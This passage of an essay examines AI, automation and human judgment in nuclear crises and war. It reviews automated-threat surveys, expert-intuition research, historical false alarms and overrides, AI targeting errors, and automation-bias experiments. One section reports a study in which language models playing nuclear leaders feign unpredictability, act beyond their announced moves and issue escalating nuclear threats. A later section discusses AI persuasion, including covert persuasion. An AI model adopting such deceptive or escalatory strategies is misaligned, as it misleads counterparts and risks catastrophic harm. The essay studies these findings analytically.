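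In September 2023, 800 members of the public read a version of this scenario. People who read the automated version thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin also rose, from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, 42% to 47% of each group supported defying him.

The first study had told people that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second study in February 2024, with about 1,060 people. People again found the automated threat more believable. They also seemed more willing to back down, but this time the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

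The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British parliament, who each read both versions in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the other one. Yet they didn't find it any more believable, and put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39% in both cases.

The public and the politicians reacted differently to the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, since it was new and nobody could bargain with it, and that they wanted to avoid the worst outcome. If so, the machine's unpredictability frightened them. Another possibility is that a threat from a computer would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. In the first study, the public also thought an automated system was over 13 points more likely to launch by mistake,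 which raises the risk to the victim whether it refuses or gives in.

In both versions, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) made the large assumption that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. They acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that verifying this would be extremely difficult. A country won't hand over its launch software for inspection, and if automated threats work, it has every reason to pretend to have such a system, so it could bluff about automation as easily as Nixon could bluff about being mad. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and strongly oppose building such systems, which could start a war over a false alarm.

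These experiments measured what people say about an imaginary crisis, so they can't show how a government would behave. But they give no sign that a threat needs a human temper behind it, and members of the public found the threat more convincing when the human was removed.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

Language models can also feign madness. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose its actual move from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

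Google's Gemini 3 Flash adopted a strategy very like Nixon's. It did what it had announced only 50% of the time, compared with 72–75% for the other two models, and it mentioned unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns. In its private notes it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". Some of this may have been role-play, since the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

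The tool didn't work very well. Gemini won four of its twelve games against other models. That isn't conclusive, because a model with an even chance in every game would do that badly about one time in five. But its rivals rated its announcements highly credible only 21% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other models' announcements.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with eight wins out of twelve. It usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but often went further than announced once the crisis became serious. This pattern was visible in the record of earlier turns, but its rivals did not adjust to it.

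OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all of them with a deadline. It lost all four games without one, in which it nearly always held back. As a deadline approached, it could suddenly abandon this restraint. In one crisis, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier caution as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won the game.

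In two other deadline games, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but a simulated accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Payne's rules occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent such accidents. Payne also can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from other differences between the scenarios.

GPT-5.2's success is a good example of surprise without emotion. Its opponents had learned to expect a pattern of behavior, and the model departed from it. It is unclear whether the model planned this, but an opponent that remembered earlier games with deadlines might have predicted it.

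The games also cast doubt on whether an AI would back down from a human madman. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other model backed off only 25% of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. A leader who tried to frighten such a model with a show of fury could provoke a nuclear exchange instead.

Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, which may behave differently. Unlike the 2024 wargame with national security experts, Payne's study had no human players, so it can't show whether people are better or worse than AI at this kind of bluffing.

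### Provoking and persuading

An enemy can also exploit a predictable temper by provoking it. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, wanted France to start a war. He shortened a telegram about a meeting between his king and the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week and went on to lose. French pride might have deterred someone who wanted peace, but it was useful to Bismarck.

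An AI trying to do the same would need to find the right words for a particular person. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Changing someone's mind and making them lose their temper are different tasks, but both involve working out what a person responds to.

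Persuasion seems to be much weaker when it has to stay hidden. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation.

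An enemy therefore probably couldn't influence a country's leaders much by slipping a few slanted remarks into their everyday software, at least if leaders react like ordinary users and the remarks are as mild as those in the experiment. Open argument looks more dangerous, though people can refuse to take part. Leaders in a crisis have less choice, because they have to read and answer the other side's messages, which an AI may have drafted to make them angry.

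## Expert intuition in war and crisis

A commander who receives an alarming message may have only minutes to respond, too little time to compare every option. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls instinct "the mark of a good commander", and Ritter holds that no one can program trained intuition. Research on experts helps explain such intuition, which can be excellent when people have had the right kind of practice, but war provides that practice only for some decisions.

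### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, used the word "intuition" for solving a problem quickly without being able to describe in detail how. He thought this was simply recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of information that supplies the answer. People do the same when they recognize from a friend's voice on the phone that the friend is tired. Simon and William Chase estimated that chess masters recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn.

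In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting companies make decisions. They expected the commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare them, but the commanders usually thought of only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the steps of this process, known as recognition-primed decision:

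1. The commander recognises the situation as similar to earlier ones, which brings a plausible action to mind.
2. He imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work here.
3. If it would, he goes ahead. If it has a flaw, he tries to fix it.
4. If he can't easily fix it, he moves on to the next most plausible action and imagines that one.

Suppose a fire commander arrives at a burning house and thinks of sending a crew in through the front door. He pictures them crossing the living room, realises that a fire in the basement may have weakened the floor, and sends them round the back instead, without ever drawing up a list of options.

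Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could similarly tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were responding to. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used what they found to train new nurses.

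### Formulas that match or beat experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl took a much less favorable view of experts. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as how well students would do and whether patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the psychologists had. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better in 63, people in 8, and neither had a clear lead in 65.

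The formulas were often wrong too. Much of their advantage over experts came from consistency, since experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he built a formula that imitated how that person weighed the 11 scores, then tested both on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It kept the clinician's general approach but left out the variation from case to case, so the part of the clinicians' judgment that a formula couldn't predict mostly made their diagnoses worse, which counts against the idea that an expert's unpredictability is a strength.

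### When to trust a hunch

Klein's co-author, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had learned to distrust intuition as a young man in the Israeli army. He interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed his assessments were practically worthless, but he remained just as confident in them.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, but after several years of discussion they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only in an environment regular enough to contain useful cues. People also need long practice in that environment, with prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to whether it is right.

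A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know which card will come next, but they can learn which bets tend to pay off. Practice can teach the wrong lesson if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early twentieth century who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

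Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as uncertain but regular enough for skill to develop. Gerras and Hill, who teach at the US Army War College, are more doubtful. In *Meat Versus Machines*, they argue that war rarely offers a stable environment, repeated practice or clear feedback. Conditions change, results arrive late, and a bad decision may kill the person who could have learned from it.

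Both views make sense if some military decisions allow more practice than others. A patrol leader may look for signs of an ambush every day and find out within minutes whether he was right. A general may decide only once whether to open a second front, and historians may still disagree decades later about whether he was right. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise". In a 1992 review of professions, James Shanteau listed photo interpreters and test pilots among those with real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those who performed poorly.

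Military Times' *The Pentagon wants ‘decision advantage.’ Is that enough?* (2026) quotes Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander who served through two decades of war, as saying that people like him know how fast a situation can deteriorate, and that the military loses this judgment when they retire. That is believable for the kind of fighting they practised, but it is less clear how much of their judgment would carry over to a war full of drones and jammed radios. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose long experience of other fires had not taught them what would happen in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports. Nobody has much experience of nuclear crises.

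Fletcher's claim that people notice the detail that breaks the usual rule has some support. Kahneman and Klein agree that real experts can often tell when a situation fits no familiar pattern. But knowing that the usual answer may fail doesn't give an expert a better one, and finding it may take slow, deliberate thought.

### No inherent advantage

Gerras and Hill think it is a mistake to assume that machines can never match human intuition. They distinguish three meanings of "intuition".

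Metaphysical intuition is access to truth through a spiritual source. Gerras and Hill reject it as a basis for policy because no test could show it to be wrong.

Evolutionary intuition is the set of gut feelings that helped our ancestors survive. They are often useful, but they also make the earth seem flat. Gerras and Hill argue that AI, which did not evolve as humans did, only has to achieve the same results, by whatever means.

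They take expert intuition more seriously, but think it is least reliable in complex, uncertain situations, where its defenders usually say it is most needed. They also make two arguments about how AI learns.

AI no longer needs a large dataset for every new task, which weakens the claim that machines are helpless whenever data are scarce. A language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, or from a description alone, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A fire commander draws on earlier fires in the same way, and a truly new kind of crisis could mislead either.

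The other argument is that AI can lose the same battle thousands of times in simulation and learn from each defeat. That worked in Stratego, but war is much harder to simulate. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, recalls a warning by the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed, and that the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. Computers are far more powerful now, but a simulation still depends on assumptions about what the enemy will do.

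Officers can also learn from simulations. According to Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026), the US Army Command and General Staff College held a war game with AI in November 2025, and novice planners applied army doctrine in greater depth. The article calls for AI-based games to become the default in the college's planning exercises. These games could give officers much of the practice that war doesn't, but the feedback would come from the software's model of war. If that model is wrong, officers and machines may both learn bad habits and be confident in them.

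Gerras and Hill seem right to argue that armies should test whether expert intuition is a human strength instead of assuming that it is. They accept that it may turn out to be one, and they don't show that AI already has better intuition than a good commander.

### What cheaper prediction leaves for people

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) defend human commanders on different grounds. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters. In an example from The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, an AI can predict rain, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

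Goldfarb and Lindsay expect demand for judgment to rise as prediction gets easier, because the two are used together. They would let machines handle much of logistics, where data are plentiful and the goals are clear. They think people have the advantage in strategy and command, because the data are poor and the aims are disputed. They would have people and machines share intelligence and planning, which they place in between.

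A recent trial at Nellis Air Force Base fits this forecast. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that an AI system produced plans in under a minute, rated 97% for viability, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%. The comparison is weaker because, according to War on the Rocks, the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand and the trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the AI's output an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish.

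Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument gives little reason to think expert intuition will remain a human advantage, though. They count recognising a pattern and recalling what it means as prediction, which machines are making easier. They leave people mainly the task of deciding what a war is for and how much harm is acceptable. A language model can weigh competing aims once someone has stated them, so armies could delegate more of this task than they could in 2020. Governments still have good reasons to keep the final decision, but those reasons concern who should be responsible for a war and would apply equally if leaders were predictable.

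Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if an AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem, as the Marines did with their cardboard box. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, agrees that AI won't end strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing and enemies will feed AI false signals. But the side that springs the surprise may have planned it with AI. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack human judgment directly, with disinformation and attempts to divide allies, so relying on people creates weaknesses too.

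### Reasoning from clues

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that more data and computing power won't make AI fit to command. They argue that machine learning is inductive, meaning that it generalises from past cases, while command requires abduction, which is reasoning from a puzzling fact to its best explanation, and that the two kinds of logic aren't interchangeable. For example, if scouts report that the enemy's campfires are burning but the camp is silent, a commander has to judge whether the enemy has fled or is waiting in the woods.

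This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. An AI agent repairing software detects that a program has failed, suggests a cause, changes the code and checks whether the failure is gone. That looks very much like abduction, even though its underlying model learned from past examples. But this doesn't show that the agent would be good at interpreting a silent camp, because a commander who guesses wrong about the woods may not get another try, while a programmer can run the code again.

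Hunter and Bowen also raise undecidability, the mathematical fact that for some kinds of question, no procedure can always find the answer. They cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering can represent any computer program, so no algorithm can work out who will win from every position. War may be at least as complicated, but a human general can't calculate the outcome of every position either.

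### Losing the trained eye

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are more concerned with whether armies will keep producing good commanders than with whether AI can match one. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for the ability to quickly see what matters in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability by making decisions themselves, so they lose it if they get used to accepting a machine's recommendations. A 2025 report from the Australian National University raises the same concern about leaders who decide whether to go to war.

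This is plausible because people develop expertise through feedback on their own judgments. An officer who approves a machine's plan finds out whether that plan worked, but learns little about how his own would have turned out.

A commander using AI to select targets may not see the alternatives to its recommendation. War on the Rocks describes this as a "triage trap". In one scenario, aircraft have a few minutes of fuel left, an AI highlights one building as a target, and the commander never considers the options that the software filtered out. Even a commander determined to think independently can choose only from the options on the screen.

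Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn that forces that use similar AI systems will start to think alike and miss the same deceptions. Thinking alike could make them easier to predict too, because an enemy with a copy of the shared model could test it on imaginary battles. Shared doctrine already has a similar but weaker effect on human officers.

Nobody yet knows how large the loss of skill will be. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, launched only in June 2026, so no officer has spent a career with it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat suggest that military academies should make officers explain their reasoning in writing, practise challenging the AI and stay able to work without it. Without measures like these, any advantage human intuition has could shrink even if AI stopped improving.

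### The broken leg

Meehl described a kind of case where a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but his psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take the broken leg into account, so the psychologist can safely ignore its prediction. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought psychologists rarely have such clear evidence and so should rarely overrule a good formula.

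*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes a real case similar to the broken-leg example. A student told an adviser about a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances. The adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student got high grades. The college's algorithm had no information about the condition.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) shows that people can add information a formula lacks even when their own forecasts are worse than the formula's. Suppose several besieged garrisons each have food for 20 days. Those with high morale hold out for 22 days and those with low morale for 18. A formula based only on the food records always predicts 20, so it is off by 2 days. An officer who has talked to deserters knows about morale but overestimates the food, so he predicts 27 days for high morale and 23 for low, which is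 5 days too many each time. But adding 2 days to the formula's forecast when the officer says 27, and subtracting 2 when he says 23, gives exactly the right answer.

The officer's estimate is useful because the officer knows something the formula leaves out, not because the estimate is hard to predict. An enemy who had overheard the deserters could predict it perfectly, and it would be just as useful. The advantage ends once somebody gives the machine data on morale. It will last longest for facts that people notice but don't record, and armies are recording more and more.

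People can also see exceptions to an algorithm's prediction where there are none. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they did so, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, so some people do have useful information or know how to use it. The same may have been true of Stanislav Petrov when he decided to disbelieve a missile warning.

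### Harder to explain, but not harder to foresee

Even when experts can't say how they reached a decision, an observer can predict it without knowing the reasons, as long as similar situations tend to produce similar choices. The nurses couldn't explain their hunches at first, but researchers identified the signs behind those hunches and taught other people to recognize them.

Recognition may even make a commander easier to predict. If officers learn the same patterns in training and act on the first option that seems workable, many will choose the same one. An enemy who has studied their training and earlier battles can try to predict that choice. The enemy can also imitate the cues that trigger it, for instance by staging a panicked retreat to draw a pursuit into an ambush. This is an inference from how recognition works, not a finding about real commanders, but armies have used feigned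 retreats since ancient times.

Exceptional experts are harder to anticipate. Kahneman and Klein note that the chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own. Their best moves surprised those rivals but would not surprise a modern chess program that plays better than either of them. This kind of surprise depends on knowing more than the opponent, so it fades as the opponent improves.

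A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that as AI gets better at strategy, commanders will struggle to understand its most creative decisions in time to use them. If human experts gained an advantage from making choices that are hard to explain, AI would have the same advantage.

An enemy may still fail to predict a commander's hunch in an unusual crisis, especially if there are few records of how that commander has acted before. But with so little evidence, the enemy might also fail to predict a carefully reasoned decision.

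## When people overrode machines, and when they did not

Defenders of human command often point to people who correctly rejected a computer's warning. An override is a person's decision to reject or act against an automated system's report or recommendation, and Stanislav Petrov's is the most famous. Cases like his are a good argument for keeping people involved in dangerous decisions. But these people mostly reasoned from facts the computer hadn't used, and they weren't being erratic. People have also done great harm by trusting a machine too much, or by misreading one that was right.

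### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983 Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes that autumn as tense. The United States was preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and NATO was organising an exercise centred on using tactical nuclear weapons there.

Petrov told his story 30 years later in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". The alert had the highest reliability rating. Four more launch alerts followed, and the message changed to "missile strike". His instructions were to go by the computer. He froze at first, then phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

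His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with enough missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and five were not enough. He also distrusted the satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains that Petrov was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's programs, and that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. A separate group of operators told him they had seen no missiles. He also found the alert suspiciously clear because it had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks.

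Ground radar showed no missiles either, but it could not have detected any until some minutes after launch, so this was weak evidence at first.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the small number of missiles could matter. Suppose the satellites produce a convincing false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of a real American attack on any given night is one in 10,000. An alarm is then ten times as likely to be false as real. Now suppose half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real attack in 20 would begin that way. A report of five missiles is then ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, which makes the alarm 100 times as likely to be false as real. Petrov was much less confident that the alarm was false, and later put the chances at 50-50. But anyone who knew what he knew could have reasoned the same way.

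RFE/RL reports that Petrov also said he had "a funny feeling in my gut", and Chatham House describes him as trusting a gut feeling. That fits the theory that intuition is recognition, since Petrov had worked on the system's software and had good reason to feel uneasy about it. His unease was justified, because a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out the reflection had failed.

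Petrov thought that his colleagues, career soldiers trained to obey, would have passed the warning on, so an American planner might have struggled to predict what the duty officer would do that night. But the Soviet Union benefited because Petrov was right about the warning, not because his response was hard to predict.

Experts disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war. The BBC says that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation, and the nuclear strategist Bruce Blair argued that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have ordered it. But Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning after him. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces to absorb an attack and then strike back, so its leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating.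 The alarm might well have ended harmlessly even if Petrov had told his superiors it was real, though nobody knows what they would have done.

### A 46-cent chip

American warning systems also produced false alarms, including several in 1979 and 1980 at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. In the first, on 3 October 1979, a radar detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit and misidentified it as a missile launched from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon woke William Odom, an aide to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a launch off the coast of Oregon.

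Five weeks later, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning displays during a test. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes Brzezinski's account of that night, as told to the future CIA director Robert Gates. Odom phoned to say that 250 missiles were coming, then phoned back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He didn't wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

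Brzezinski had no hunch that the warning was false. He believed it until he heard from a second set of sensors.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD continuously tested its lines to other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. SAC's staff phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC still told its bomber crews to start their engines.

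Within minutes, officers at every command post decided the data were wrong, and they gave three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A computer with access to all the displays could have checked at least the first and third.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had worked properly even though the electronics had failed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents, gives a less favorable account. NORAD judged the data false at 2:40, but nine minutes later a Pentagon duty officer called a higher-level conference, which set off a series of precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater say the officer wanted to make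 sure everyone knew there was no threat. SAC didn't end its alert until 2:58.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines, although by then everybody knew the system was producing errors.

The officers at SAC were following orders to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. After the two incidents, SAC made the response more sensible by changing those orders. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before acting.

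Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would keep a future false alarm from causing anything irreversible. Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan doubted this. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during the earlier false alarm, or the two countries had been in a serious dispute, American officers might have been jumpier and done something worse.

### A panicking captain

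The Cuban missile crisis shows how dangerous a jumpy officer can be. People often mention Vasily Arkhipov with Petrov, but Arkhipov restrained a person, and no machine had given a false warning.

On the night of 27 October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo, had to surface near American ships to charge its batteries. National Security Archive (2022) published a translation of the only known public account by Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 shells around it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and shocked. According to other submariners, he thought the war had started, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov,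 who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called the captain back and calmed him down.

The details of this exchange are uncertain because none of the men who later described it had witnessed it, and Arkhipov, who had, avoided mentioning the nuclear torpedo or his own part in the decision. He said only that it soon "became clear" that the planes were firing past the submarine.

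If the story is right, Savitsky acted as defenders of human unpredictability say people do. He acted on fear in a way that surprised the American crews, who didn't know the submarine had a nuclear torpedo. His unpredictability nearly got both sides killed. Arkhipov prevented that by looking carefully at what the Americans were doing, and the blocked stairway luckily gave him time to do so.

### The wrong aircraft number

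On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's advanced combat system, Aegis, used radar and computers to track and identify aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the navy's investigation found the crew had misread the data. They thought the airliner was descending at the speed of a fighter jet, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

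Part of the confusion came from how the computers numbered aircraft. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the captain, Will Rogers, asked about track number 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was accurate, but by then the computer had reassigned 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf and was tracking the airliner as 4131.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the shootdown as a harmful override. It says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The renumbering suggests that the machine was partly at fault. Admiral William Crowe, the top American officer, doubted that the famous errors were decisive. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* that the crew would have treated the unidentified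 plane as a threat anyway, and that Rogers already had permission to fire when he heard that it was descending.

David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, could see on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing, and that it wasn't emitting the signals of a fighter. He correctly decided it was an airliner. But he assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, with their better radar, knew more than he did. He deferred to the more advanced machine and didn't give Rogers the independent opinion he needed.

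That is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A plainer example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the system had misidentified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and nobody stopped it from firing.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the army ran Patriot with how the navy ran Aegis. The technology was similar, but the two services had different doctrine and training. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the comparison, concludes in a summary that such differences can build automation bias into an organisation or reduce it, though accidents remain possible either way. If so, how well people check a machine depends much more on what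 their employer has taught them than on any natural tendency to doubt computers.

### Minab and the Chinese ship

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating reports that outdated data was the likely cause, and that the school was one of 1,000 targets that the United States struck that day with the help of Palantir's Maven, an AI system for planning and directing attacks.

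People disagree about how much the AI was to blame. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir has since upgraded the system to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

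Old data could mislead a careful human planner as easily as a computer. Speed also matters, since a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Even 50 teams sharing all the work that day would each have had just over an hour per target. Planners had presumably prepared many of the targets earlier, which gave them more time but made the information more likely to be out of date. An officer who approves a target by looking at the same old record as the software adds very little protection.

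Keating cites a report in +972 Magazine that Israeli soldiers in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. But Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of soldiers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On that view, the soldiers were carrying out a policy that people had set rather than failing to override a machine.

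In September 2026 CNN reported that officials had caught an AI mistake that, according to one source, "almost started a war". Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report from that spring which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds, from CNN's findings, that armed troops were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that an analyst had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which had misidentified it.

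The analyst had used AI first to interpret the cargo and then to write up the result as a standard intelligence report. The second use may have done as much harm as the first, because readers who might have doubted a chatbot's answer received it in a format they were used to trusting. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials, the government had no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

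Nobody has explained publicly why the officials looked again. It could have been a hunch, a routine review or a doubt about one detail. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad analysts hid their uncertainty long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

### Cadets and the wrong advice

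Experiments can measure how often people follow a machine's wrong advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each plane was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

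| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice from the AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. The public hardly responded to either fact. Good judgment here meant paying attention to evidence of reliability, which is fairly predictable behavior.

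The practice scores may explain part of the gap more simply. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores in their statistical model, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

They also report that cadets rejected *correct* advice in 44.4% of these rounds, and the public in 45.1%. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of distrust in machines. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which a person's first answer already agreed with the AI. In many of the "rejections", people may therefore have sensibly kept a right answer.

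Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, came closer to Petrov's situation. It asked 113 people to decide in under two minutes whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike on North Korea. In the final scenario, 25 early-warning indicators suggested that the risk was low, but an AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended attacking first. Of the participants whose AI had been reliable in four earlier scenarios, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no AI.

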